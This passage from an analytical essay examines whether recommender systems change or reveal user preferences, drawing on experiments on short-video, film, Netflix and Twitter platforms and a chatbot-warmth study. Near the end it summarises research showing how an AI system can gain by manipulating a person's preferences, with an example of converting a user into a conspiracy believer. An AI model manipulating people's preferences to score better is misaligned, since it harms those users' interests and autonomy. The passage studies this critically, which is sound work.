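Other researchers interpret similar logs without giving the recommender any role in changing preferences. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) infer preference shifts from users' histories to improve recommendations, and attribute the shifts to unobserved events such as a pregnancy. They accept that past clicks may influence later preferences, but omit this effect because it is "not easy to be inferred from pure interactions", and report that their model predicts better without it. Better prediction is a sensible reason to leave the effect out of a prediction tool,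 but it is not evidence that the effect is absent.

### One click log, two explanations

A small example shows why better estimation would not settle the matter. Each evening a viewer chooses between a jazz video and a football clip. In model A her tastes are fixed and she has a habit stock *H*, which counts the jazz videos she has watched. The log-odds that she chooses jazz are

−2 + 0.5*H*.

Model B has no stock. The log-odds equal a taste parameter θ, which starts at −2 and rises by 0.5 each time she watches jazz.

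Both models give her a 12 percent chance of choosing jazz on the first evening. After one jazz video the chance is 18 percent, after two it is 27, after three 38 and after four 50. Suppose her log for five evenings reads football, jazz, jazz, football, jazz. Under either model the probability of that log is

0.88 × 0.12 × 0.18 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.4 percent.

The same is true of any other log, because θ always equals −2 + 0.5*H*. Even a million users or randomly assigned feeds would not help tell the models apart, since they predict the same responses to every sequence of menus. This is an instance of the equivalence between changes in taste and changes in price. Given these logs, Carroll and colleagues' method would find a shift in preference under both models.

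A break from the app shows whether the effect of past viewing fades, but it separates habit from taste only if one assumes that habits fade and tastes do not. In this example, the viewer watches four jazz videos and then stays off the app for a month. In model A, her chance of choosing jazz falls from 50 to 27 percent if her habit stock halves in that time, but stays at 50 percent if the stock is a skill that she never loses. Model B can produce the same two results, since her chance stays at 50 percent if her taste does not change and falls to 27 percent if θ drifts halfway back towards −2.

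### A viewer who is only learning what she likes

A third viewer has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. An evening of jazz is worth 2 more to her than an evening of football, but she starts out believing the difference is −2, as firmly as if she had already had four such evenings of jazz. Her log-odds of choosing jazz equal her current estimate of the difference, which is the average over those four imaginary evenings and all her real evenings of jazz.

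| Jazz videos watched | Models A and B | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 18% | 23% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 88% | 66% |
| 12 | 98% | 73% |

The first video raises her estimate by 0.8 and the fourth by less than 0.3, because each new evening counts for less in a longer average. Her chance of choosing jazz never exceeds 88 percent, however much jazz she watches. If her first jazz evening is bad and feels like −7, her estimate drops to −3 and her chance of choosing jazz to 5 percent, whereas in models A and B no jazz video can lower that chance.

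A researcher can therefore use logs to distinguish this learner from the other two viewers, but not from every viewer whose tastes change. Dean and Morgenstern also study a version of their rule in which the steps shrink with experience, and Curmei and colleagues' conditioning rule lets a taste fall after a disappointment. A modeller who combined these two features could make the taste parameter move exactly as the learner's estimate does.

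Learning need not lead people to the truth, either. The players who bought imaginary fruits in the preference discovery experiment kept some false beliefs because they stopped trying new things. In a theoretical paper, *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (April 2026) show that someone can keep consuming a thing and still stay wrong about how much she likes it if a platform controls what she consumes alongside it.

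In their model, a person experiences goods in bundles and notices only how much she enjoyed the whole. She compares this with what she expected and spreads the surprise over the parts:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × surprise.

The weights depend on which goods a listener has consumed together in the past. Suppose she would get 6 from a piano ballad and 6 from a piece of free jazz, but believes that ballads are worth 4 and free jazz 8. The app gives her playlists with one of each. She expects 12 and on average gets 12, so she has no reason to correct either belief. If the app never offers the two separately, she learns the value of the pair more and more precisely but learns nothing about how much each piece contributes.

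A different playlist can make a mistaken estimate worse. With two ballads and one piece of free jazz, she expects 16 and on average gets 18. Suppose she is equally unsure about both kinds of music, and her uncertainty about each is as large as the random variation in her enjoyment from one evening to the next. Her estimate for ballads then rises from 4 to about 4.7, closer to the truth. But she also attributes some of the extra enjoyment to free jazz, so that estimate rises from 8 to about 8.3, although it was already too high. If the app had shown her only a single piece of free jazz, she would have expected 8, on average got 6, and lowered her estimate to 7. Della Lena and colleagues prove that people learn their tastes fastest when goods are shown one at a time and equally often.

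A platform can slow someone's learning using only her history, by repeating the combinations she has had most often, since she learns least from them. Della Lena and colleagues connect this with the tendency of real recommenders to favour what is already popular. To freeze her beliefs completely, the platform would have to know both what she likes and what she wrongly thinks she likes. A seller who cares mainly about future profits may want her to learn. In their model, such a seller protects a false belief when the overrated product earns more than the best product would if she knew its true value, and otherwise helps her discover the better product.

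The model assumes a very capable learner who remembers every bundle and in effect runs a regression on her own enjoyment. Della Lena and colleagues point out that even she can look as if she makes up her preferences on the spot, with valuations that shift depending on which items she had together.

Suppose the app drops its playlists after a year and starts showing single videos. The viewer discovers that she values free jazz less than she thought and ballads more, so she chooses ballads more often. The log records a change of feed followed by a lasting change in what she picks from the same menu. Carroll and colleagues' method would treat this as a preference shift caused by the new feed, although her tastes had been the same all year and the old feed had kept her from discovering them.

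## Field experiments on deployed recommenders

Simulations show what a recommender would do to people who followed an assumed rule. Experiments on working platforms involve real people, but unlike in the soap and phone experiments, the recommender can change too. The soap dispensers stayed the same after researchers stopped rewarding households for washing their hands. A recommender collects data on users' responses during the experiment and may keep showing them different things afterward. If users still behave differently weeks later, they may have changed, the recommender may have changed, or both. How much researchers can learn about preferences from such an experiment therefore depends on what they held fixed.

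### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted these clips to a random 10 percent of its users. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

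The promotion was very slight. The app's recommender scores each video for each user, based on factors such as the time of day, and sends the highest-scoring ones. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a bonus to the scores of the sleep reminders for users in the campaign group. For example, if a reminder scored 0.62 and needed 0.70 to get into the feed, a bonus of 0.10 would put it there. The bonus ended once a user had received one reminder. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most one of the roughly 3,200 videos that user received over the eight days.

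About 18 percent of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of other users. During the campaign, the group used the app 2.2 percent more overall than other users did, and 14.8 percent more between 1 and 5 a.m. They did not watch more live streams, which the promotion did not affect. The table shows how long the effects lasted, using weekly figures that differ slightly from these daily ones.

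| | Campaign week | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 5 | Week 7 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +1.0% | +0.9% | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +6.0% | +4.4% | +4.2% | +3.6% |

The lasting rise in night use is well established, but the later figures for total use are only just distinguishable from zero. Luo and colleagues estimate that night use rose by 93 percent among people who received a reminder because of the campaign. But they calculate this percentage relative to the average night use of all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign. Anyone who received a promoted reminder was already using the app at night, so the increase relative to their own usual night use was probably much smaller.

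### What the recommender may have learned

Luo and colleagues argue that the effect lasted because the recommender had learned more about these users. A recommender that rarely shows someone jazz gets little evidence that she likes it, so it keeps showing her very little. A promotion can break this pattern by producing responses the recommender would not otherwise have received.

In their model, θ is the share of the feed that a user would ideally like one kind of video to have, and λ is its actual share. The quality of the match is

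1 − (θ − λ)².

The platform starts with an estimate of θ, called *m*₀, and sets λ equal to it. After observing the user's responses, it has a new estimate,

*m* = (1 − ω)*m*₀ + ωθ,

where ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the responses are more informative. Changing the feed has a cost *K*, so the platform changes it only if the expected improvement is greater than *K*. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when *m* differs from *m*₀ by more than √*K*.

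Suppose the viewer would like half of her feed to be jazz, but the app estimates that she wants 10 percent, and *K* is 0.04. The estimate must move by more than 0.2 before the feed changes. Her few responses to jazz in an ordinary week have an ω of 0.25, which raises the estimate only to 0.2, so the feed doesn't change. A week of promotion has an ω of 0.75, which raises the estimate to 0.4. Her feed becomes 40 percent jazz, and the quality of the match rises from 0.84 to 0.99. She watches more after the promotion ends, although she would have liked this feed all along.

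The example can't show whether preferences changed in the real campaign, because the model assumes that θ is constant.

Luo and colleagues therefore also examined what the app recommended. Over the next eight weeks, the campaign group's feeds contained relatively more gaming, anime and sports videos and fewer about cars, farming and books. The largest gains were generally in categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds before the campaign. This suggests that the recommender had changed its estimate of these users' interests.

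### Whether the users changed too

The campaign could also have affected users directly. The reminders might have persuaded people that late-night viewing was enjoyable, appealed to them as a novelty, or drawn their attention to celebrities. Luo and colleagues reply that such effects should fade quickly and be limited to videos similar to the promoted clips, whereas the effects they found lasted for weeks and extended to many kinds of video.

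This is a reasonable argument against novelty, but a habit can outlast whatever started it. The extra night use halved after the campaign week and then declined slowly, much as it would if people had formed a habit of staying up and were gradually losing it. Luo and colleagues answer that a habit would repeat people's earlier viewing patterns and not change the mix of videos in their feeds. But people who habitually watch late can still watch new things, and a recommender that adapts to users would also respond to their new habits.

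They examine more closely whether the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrity videos. If so, they reason, users should have become more likely to play the celebrity videos they were offered, and others like them. The share of recommended videos that users played rose slightly in almost every category, but no more in those related to celebrities. They conclude that the link with celebrity content came from the recommender's choices, not the users'.

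But a change in taste could produce the same pattern, because the recommender reacts to what users do. Suppose a viewer's feed includes 100 celebrity videos and she plays 27 of them. A reminder makes her like celebrities more, so she starts playing 30. The recommender then sends her 120, including some weaker ones, and she plays 32, or about 27 percent again. Celebrity videos now make up more of her feed and she plays about the same share of them, even though the process began with a change in her taste.

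The small rise across almost all categories is also ambiguous. Luo and colleagues think the recommender got better at picking videos within each category, but they acknowledge that they can't fully exclude the possibility that users became keener to watch videos of any kind. They point out that live-stream viewing did not rise, which is good evidence that users had not become more attached to the whole app. But someone who had formed a habit of scrolling through short videos might not watch more live streams either.

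Luo and colleagues also doubt that one short clip could be such a powerful advertisement, but the recommender had only one promoted clip per user to learn from. More plausibly, the clip led some people to stay on the app longer during the campaign, which gave the recommender many more responses to learn from and the users more practice at staying up late. Both effects could then have kept night use high.

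The changes in the feeds are somewhat puzzling. Gaming videos gained the most, rising from 3.92 to about 4.07 percent of the feed in the following eight weeks. Only about 16 percent of the group received a reminder because of the campaign, so the rise among those users would have to be about 24 percent of the average share. Celebrity videos rose only from 2.03 to about 2.04 percent. Music's share fell, although eleven of the 28 celebrities were singers.

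Some of these shifts may be due to chance. The category figures treat each of a user's days as separate evidence, although someone who watches gaming videos on Monday will probably watch them on Tuesday too. For total use, counting each user once a week makes the margin of error about two and a half times as large. Luo and colleagues checked that the two groups had been alike in traits such as gender and previous hours of use, but these checks don't cover the kinds of video each group had been watching.

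Their account also predicts that the recommender should have learned most from the campaign about users who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. Celebrity videos' share of the feed did rise most in two of the middle groups, by 1.1 and 1.7 percent, but the differences between groups are too uncertain to count as evidence. These figures also come from the campaign week, so they don't show what the recommender did after the promotion ended.

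Recommender learning is still a likely cause of the lasting effect, since the platform uses people's viewing to choose what they see next. But the experiment randomised only the promotion, and afterwards the recommender and the users could keep changing in response to each other. The comparison group was not completely isolated from the promotion either, because the recommender learns from everyone's data. Luo and colleagues point out that this would make them underestimate the campaign's effect.

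### What people expected of a film

Researchers had more control over the recommender on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them, and they also asked users what they expected to like. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) examines whether recommendations work by bringing films to people's attention or by giving them information about the films.

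The experiment started with the 750 unseen films that the site predicted each user would like most. The researchers ranked these by predicted rating, split them into groups of three with adjacent ranks, and randomly assigned one film in each group to be recommended, one to appear only in a survey, and one to serve as a control. This gave each user three sets of 250 films, with about the same predicted ratings in each set, which stayed fixed for about six months. The analysis covers 1,006 users.

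When users visited the site, the survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films. For each film, users reported the rating they expected to give and how sure they were, without seeing the site's own prediction. The home page then displayed eight "top picks" with predicted ratings, all from the recommendation set. The survey exposed users to films in the survey-only set without this endorsement.

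The table shows the chance that a user watched a film during the study. It covers the groups of three in which the survey or the home page had displayed at least one film.

| How the researchers counted viewing | Control films | Added by exposure | Further added by recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new rating | 1.2% | +1.1 points | +1.3 points |
| Rating or date showing a recent viewing | 1.2% | +0.2 points | +1.8 points |

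Recommendation clearly matters by either measure, but exposure accounts for almost half of the total effect in the first row and a tenth in the second. The second row is more believable. The survey asked people to rate any films they had already seen, so the first row may include films they had watched years earlier.

The last column still doesn't isolate the effect of information. A recommended film appeared on the home page, perhaps on several visits, and users could click on it for details. In the survey, they saw a film only briefly and could not click on it. Some of what Aridor and colleagues attribute to information may therefore come from more exposure or greater convenience.

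Users' stated expectations provide a more direct test. Among films that the site had not recommended, users were 1.1 percentage points more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it, and 3 points less likely if they were completely uncertain about that rating rather than completely certain. Recommending a film had no clear average effect on users' expected ratings or uncertainty, but it had a small effect when they were very unsure to begin with. In the most uncertain cases, it lowered uncertainty by 1.7 percent of the scale and brought the expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the site's prediction.

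Multiplying these figures suggests the change in beliefs raised the chance of watching by at most about 0.1 points, even for the films users were least sure about. Recommendation as a whole added 1.2 to 1.8 points, so the measured change in beliefs explains less than a tenth of its effect. This share probably understates the role of information, because users who learned enough to watch a film straight away dropped out of the second survey for that film. Users were also much more likely to open the details page of a recommended film, which suggests they were looking for information.

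*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced consumers. This fits the idea that people discover tastes they already have, because inexperienced viewers have the most to learn about what they will enjoy.

The experiment also showed how one recommendation can affect later choices without changing anyone's taste. After people watched a film, they were more certain whether they would like similar ones. A viewer who enjoys a recommended documentary about jazz, for example, has a better idea of whether she would like another, and she may choose the next one herself. A recommendation alone did not make people more certain about similar films.

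Asking people what they expect to like separates the effects of exposure and information better than viewing records can, but it can't distinguish new information from a change in taste. Suppose a viewer predicts in January that she would give a jazz documentary three stars, and in April she predicts four. She may have learned more about the film, or she may now like jazz more. Aridor and colleagues assume that her eventual rating depends on a fixed taste, so their model would count either change as learning.

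Their respondents' predictions were accurate on average, but researchers can check them only for films that people went on to watch. People may never correct their low opinion of things they avoid, as with the imaginary fruits in the preference discovery experiment. Researchers can use *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), a public collection of such answers gathered over more than a year, to study how expectations change.

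### Viewing histories at Netflix

Asking everyone what they expect to like is impractical on a larger platform, so Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used a model to separate the effect of Netflix's recommendations from what people would have wanted to watch anyway. The researchers, most of whom worked for Netflix, fitted the model to the choices of two million American users, who had about 7,000 titles available.

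In the model, a user chooses one title a day or watches nothing. The value of a title depends on how well it matches her current preferences, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The model computes her current preferences from everything she has watched so far. To estimate the bonus, the researchers assume that after they control for Netflix's data on the user, the title and her current situation, the remaining differences in what it recommends are as good as random. This assumption would fail if the recommender used some sign of interest that the model omits. For example, if Netflix recommended a jazz film because the user had searched for one, and the model omitted that search, the estimated bonus would include the effect of an interest she already had.

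To test the model, the researchers randomly varied how prominently Netflix recommended different categories and measured which titles people switched to. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results, which is good evidence that the model describes how people respond to a change in recommendations.

According to the model, people would watch 4 percent less if Netflix went back to the kind of recommender it used about ten years earlier, and 12 percent less if it recommended the same popular titles to everyone. Someone who gets a recommendation for a title is also much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't, and the researchers divide this difference into three parts. About 51 percent comes from the recommender picking people who were already more likely to watch, and 7 percent is the effect that recommending the title would have on anyone. The remaining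 42 percent comes from recommendations having a stronger effect on the people who get them than they would on others.

Suppose an average user has a 0.34 percent chance of watching a title without a recommendation and a 1.02 percent chance with one. A user the recommender would pick has a 5.47 percent chance without it and a 10.34 percent chance with it. Someone who compared the average user without a recommendation to the picked user with one would attribute a difference of 10 percentage points to the recommendation, although it raised the picked user's chance by less than 5.

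The model does not show whether past viewing changed anyone's preferences. If a viewer has watched ten jazz documentaries, the model predicts an eleventh whether the first few created her taste or only revealed it. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling how preferences develop than in separating these two possibilities, the problem Heckman described with his urn models. Their experiment doesn't separate the two possibilities either, because it tests how people respond to recommendations, not how past viewing affected them.

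Whether jazz documentaries created a viewer's taste for jazz or only revealed it matters little for predicting what she will watch tonight, but it matters a lot for estimating what she would want if her feed had been different last year. She would have been indifferent to jazz without the documentaries if they created her taste. If they only revealed it, she would have liked jazz just as much, but Netflix would not have detected it.

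Past viewing can also affect later choices through the state of a person's account. If a recommendation leads someone to start a ten-part series on Netflix, the "continue watching" row, which the researchers don't count as a recommendation, will keep the series easy to find after the recommendation has gone. Followed accounts on other platforms can work the same way. Someone who follows ten jazz channels during a month of jazz in her feed may keep getting their videos long afterwards, even if her tastes return to what they were before.

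### Users who try to train the feed

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tests whether users choose content partly to influence later recommendations, whereas the studies so far have treated a choice as a response to the video or film itself. The researchers built their own music player, told participants different things about how its recommendation algorithm worked, and varied what participants could gain by influencing later recommendations. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adjust their behaviour to influence recommendations on real platforms. Some said they ignore things they like so that the platform won't show them too much of the same.

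Economists can describe this behaviour using a full price. Suppose a viewer would get enjoyment worth 3 from watching a jazz video tonight, but skips it because she expects it to fill next week's feed with so much jazz that she would lose 4. She looks ahead as people do in Becker and Murphy's theory, but the stock her viewing builds up is a record on the company's computers, so her own ear, habits and tastes need not change.

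If the app then lets her watch a video without using it for future recommendations, she watches the jazz. Her viewing record seems to show a new interest, although only the consequences of watching have changed. The recommender can make the opposite mistake with a viewer who watches jazz only to be recommended less football commentary, and recommend more jazz than she wants.

The experiment supports the claim that people think about the recommender when they choose. It is less useful for estimating how many choices on a real platform are strategic, because participants used a specially built player and the figure of nearly half is self-reported. Someone who once skipped a song to avoid hearing more like it could answer yes, even if she usually just plays what she likes.

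### What the studies held fixed

The table compares the four studies. In a follow-up with a common feed, users from every group would get the same recommendations after the intervention, so any remaining difference in their choices could not come from different feeds.

| Study | What the researchers varied at random | Did the ranking keep adapting? | Did they measure beliefs or valuations? | Common feed afterwards? | Explanations that survive |
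|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Promotion of one sleep reminder | Yes | No | No | Recommender learning, late-night habit, changed tastes |
| Aridor and colleagues | Which films the site could recommend or include in a survey | Only within a fixed set of films | Yes, expected ratings and certainty | No | Information, repeated exposure, convenience; changed tastes not tested |
| Zielnicki and colleagues | Prominence of different categories, to check the model | Yes | No | No | Past viewing may reveal tastes or change them |
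| *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* | Information about the algorithm, and incentives | Users' response to adaptation was the subject | A survey about strategic behaviour | No | Strategic choice, alongside ordinary liking |

A platform could run the missing follow-up fairly easily. An app could promote jazz to a random half of its users for a month. Afterwards, it could keep the usual recommender for some people in each half and show everyone else the same feed, regardless of what they had watched. Suppose that users who had seen the promotion then watched 10 percent more jazz than the others under the usual recommender, but only 3 percent more with the shared feed. Different recommendations could not explain the 3 percent, so it would have to come from the promotion's effect on the users themselves.

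The other 7 points would depend on the recommender's response, but that would not show that the recommender had only learned tastes users already had. If the promotion had made some users like jazz slightly more, the recommender might have sent them more of it, which could have increased their liking further. The identical feed would remove this later growth along with the effects of better recommendations.

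The app would also have to tell people with the identical feed that their choices would not affect what they saw next. Otherwise, someone might keep skipping jazz to keep it out of her recommendations, even though skipping no longer changed them. But telling only these people would introduce another difference between the groups, since people with the usual feed would still have a reason to choose strategically. Comparing promoted and unpromoted users with the identical feed would avoid this problem, because they would all have been told the same thing.

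## People's own reports and the judgement of welfare

Even an experiment that ends by giving every viewer the same feed can't show whether a change in what people choose is good for them. A person's choices show which of the available options she prefers, but researchers have to ask her how satisfied she is with the best of them and whether she wishes she wanted something else.

Suppose someone opens a video app at ten, meaning to watch for twenty minutes, and is still scrolling at midnight. Her log looks like that of a person who loves the app. The next morning she may say she regrets the evening, which is some evidence of a mistake. But people also regret reasonable choices that turned out badly, and by morning the pleasure is over while the tiredness remains. She may also say she would like to be someone who reads before bed. She can't express this ideal by choosing between videos, but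 stating it takes no effort, and she may only think it sounds good.

Her willingness to pay for a limit is harder to dismiss. If she pays 5 dollars a month for software that locks the app at half past ten, that points to a self-control problem, as people's use of limits did in the phone experiment. If she refuses to pay, that is weaker evidence against such a problem, because someone who doesn't foresee her late nights sees no need for a lock.

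### Posts that people engage with and posts that they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what 806 Twitter users said they wanted with what Twitter selected for them. In February 2023 the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The ranking favoured posts likely to get replies, shares and viewing time. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

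Overall, participants rated tweets from the engagement ranking slightly higher than tweets from the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the engagement ranking's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list, and judged them much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. For political tweets, what people do therefore seems to conflict with what they say they want.

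This gap doesn't show that the ranking changed anyone's preferences, because the researchers took both measurements at one point in time. People may also engage with a tweet because they dislike it. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that this happens on X (formerly Twitter). Democrats in particular reply to posts that conflict with their values, and the algorithm may respond by showing them more of these posts. Nobody has tested this explanation with an experiment.

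Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by her own answers. The new top ten contained less anger and less hostility between political sides, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A reader who thinks she should hear from people she disagrees with might object to this feed too, even though it was based on her own answers.

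Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user who engages with things she doesn't value. A reflective part of her decides whether to start a video, and an impulsive part decides how long she stays. Suppose a tempting clip holds her for thirty minutes on average and a documentary she values more holds her for ten. An app that maximizes viewing time will gain more from showing her documentaries only if she starts fewer than one in three of the tempting clips. Refusing them means giving up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, so only a user who looks far enough ahead will do it. In the model, a button that lets her signal disinterest with a little effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces the foresight she needs. But Shirali assumes that the reflective part represents her true interests, which a defender of the tempting clips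 would dispute.

### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists distinguish wanting, the drive to seek or continue something, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can come to want something more while liking it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a study of 1,996 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the chatbot's internal activations to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned participants to them.

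After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Slightly more than half of this change came from ratings of the cold versions rising, and the rest came from ratings of the warm ones falling by about 3 points.

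Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking participants each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. People with a warm version were 6 points sadder on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warm ones. By the end, people with a warm version were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate study, a single conversation had no clear effect on that inclination a month later.

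The researchers classified 23 percent of participants as wanting their chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. That is about 4 people in 100, so most of those who showed it would probably have done so with a cold chatbot too.

Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of the rise may reflect the approaching end of the study. To check these reports, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The 44 percent who did had reported much more sadness than the others, which supports the measure. But on average, people with warm versions were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

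Using a warm chatbot for a month had no discernible effect on participants' emotional or social health. Their greater attachment to it therefore seems to have done them little good, but this doesn't show that their tastes changed. In Becker and Murphy's account of tolerance, a long-term smoker gains more from having a cigarette than a new smoker does, but is less satisfied with or without one. Wanting roughly corresponds to the gain and liking to the level of satisfaction, and a single fixed utility function can account for both. Choices reveal only the gain, so people's ratings of how much they like something are useful evidence about their level of satisfaction.

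### When exposure shapes the report

If the jazz viewer says in April that she is glad her feed changed, her answer may be a result of the feed. She would be glad whether it had given her a new taste for jazz or a better ear for it. Other measures have the same problem. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a list of accounts that people had chosen to follow, but they point out that the ranking influences whom people follow. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people with warm chatbots came to see them more as friends and were more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. Their sadness at losing a chatbot may have depended partly on those beliefs.

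The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when researchers described it by its survival rate than by its death rate, though the odds were the same. The meaning of a rating may change over time too. Someone who has had twenty charming conversations may judge the next one by a higher standard and give it 70 where she would once have given it 80.

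Random assignment can show that exposure changed what people report, as it did with the chatbots, but not whether they became better judges or only more favourable ones. A report from before the exposure is free of its influence, but it comes from someone who doesn't yet know what the experience is like. In January the viewer has never followed a long jazz solo, and by April she can no longer hear one as she did then. The disagreement between her two reports is informative, but neither report is impartial.

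### One viewing record and several verdicts

Suppose the jazz viewer watches jazz instead of football on sixty evenings. An evening of football is always worth 4 to her. Jazz is worth 3 on the first ten evenings and 6 on the other fifty. If her tastes are fixed and jazz becomes worth more because she has learned how to listen to it, she gives up 10 at first and later gains 100, so she is 90 better off. With enough foresight, she would have chosen this herself.

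Suppose she is present-biased and counts the next day at half its value. On twenty of the later evenings, jazz keeps her up late, and tiredness leaves her 3 worse off the next day. She watches because she counts that loss as only 1.5, less than the evening's gain of 2, but each of these evenings leaves her worse off by 1 overall. Her total gain falls to 30, and the twenty late evenings are a mistake by her own standards. Present bias could also have led her to watch too little jazz, since the dull evenings come first and the trained ear comes later. In that case, a feed that pushed jazz would have helped her follow her own plan.

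If her tastes changed instead, each of the sixty evenings of jazz was worth 3 by her January tastes, so she lost 60 in total, but 6 by her April tastes, so she gained 120.

The scroller's case is similar, except that the harm always comes later. She scrolls for an extra hour on sixty nights. If the hour is worth 6 to her and the harm from lost sleep is 4, she gains 2 a night. If the hour is worth 5 and the harm is 8, she loses 3 a night, but a present-biased scroller still carries on because she counts the 8 as 4. Or perhaps months of scrolling changed her tastes, raising the hour's worth to her from 2 to 6, while the harm stayed at 4.

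| Description of the change | Jazz viewer | Scroller |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes and foresight | +90 | +120 |
| Fixed tastes and present bias | +30 | −180 |
| Changed tastes, by the old ones | −60 | −120 |
| Changed tastes, by the new ones | +120 | +120 |

The log of videos is the same in every row, but the choice of row also matters for policy. Similarly, Gruber and Kőszegi could not distinguish between two models of smoking that imply different cigarette taxes. Even the first row is only a limited defence of the app. In that row, a person with foresight gained from accepting what the app offered, but the app could have made her worse off by changing the offers, as the advertisement for shoes did.

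People's reports can rule out some rows of the table. In April, a scroller who knows she is present-biased would pay for a lock on the app, but one whose tastes have changed would not, even if she foresaw the change in January and wanted a lock then. Asking the same person in both months would therefore help. But it would not distinguish a scroller with fixed tastes from one whose tastes changed without warning, because neither would pay in either month.

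### Which preferences should do the judging

*Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis* (Pollak, 1978) addressed welfare when tastes are a product of economic life. Economists associate Pollak with a distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences. Conditional preferences rank goods for a person with given tastes, as when the January viewer ranks football above jazz. Unconditional preferences rank goods and tastes together, so they could compare life as a football fan with life as a jazz lover. Judging the feed requires the viewer's unconditional preferences, which her viewing log doesn't show.

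A person's choices may not reveal a single ranking even after their habits have settled. In *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, Pollak studies a model in which habits build up linearly and shows that a utility function explaining people's long-run purchases exists only if those purchases meet a restrictive condition.

In Hayashi's (2024) *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice*, the person makes the comparison herself. Her current self judges the welfare of her future self and may be willing to pay to develop certain preferences. If the January viewer would pay 30 dollars to become a jazz lover, that is a reason to approve of a feed that makes her one. But like Becker and Murphy's planner, she would be judging a life she has not lived, and an app could influence what she wants to become.

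Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, argue that economists should evaluate how needs develop as well as how far people fulfil them. A person can acquire needs whose fulfilment brings her less well-being than other needs would have. This describes the worry about the scroller well, but applying it requires a measure of well-being that doesn't depend on her present preferences. Her own ratings of her life are an obvious candidate, but exposure may have shaped those too.

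In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences an AI system should satisfy when it can influence them. They compare eight standards for deciding this and find a weakness in each. In their model, a person's "cognitive state" determines how she values each outcome, and the system's actions can change that state. The state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, so the model doesn't separate a change in taste from a change in knowledge.

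| Standard | Preferences that count | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final | Those she ends up with | The system can manipulate her into approving |
| Initial | Those she starts with | She may get stuck with them, or be miserable later |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on them |
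| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each moment, if the system leaves their development alone | The system may have almost nothing left to do |
| Myopic | Those she has now, for the next step only | Clickbait can still win |
| Privileged | One set that somebody selects as correct | Somebody has to defend the selection |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set she could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

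In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. The first is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and every later one is worth +100. By the real-time standard, the system should convert him if it will show him at least three. Most people would object, but the same numbers could apply to a difficult music course that a student hates at first and then loves. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case may not identify the right standard. Even complete knowledge of how Bob's preferences change would not settle whether the system should change them.

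For the jazz viewer with changed tastes, the initial standard gives −60, the final standard +120 and the real-time standard +90. The real-time figure matches the one for fixed tastes and foresight, because the real-time standard adds her January and April satisfaction as if they were in the same units. A single fixed utility function justifies adding them, but if her tastes changed, the comparison needs a separate defence. Under unambiguous desirability, the app should not have promoted jazz, because it is a loss by her January preferences, and the same rule would stop many good music teachers.

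### Limiting how much a system may change people

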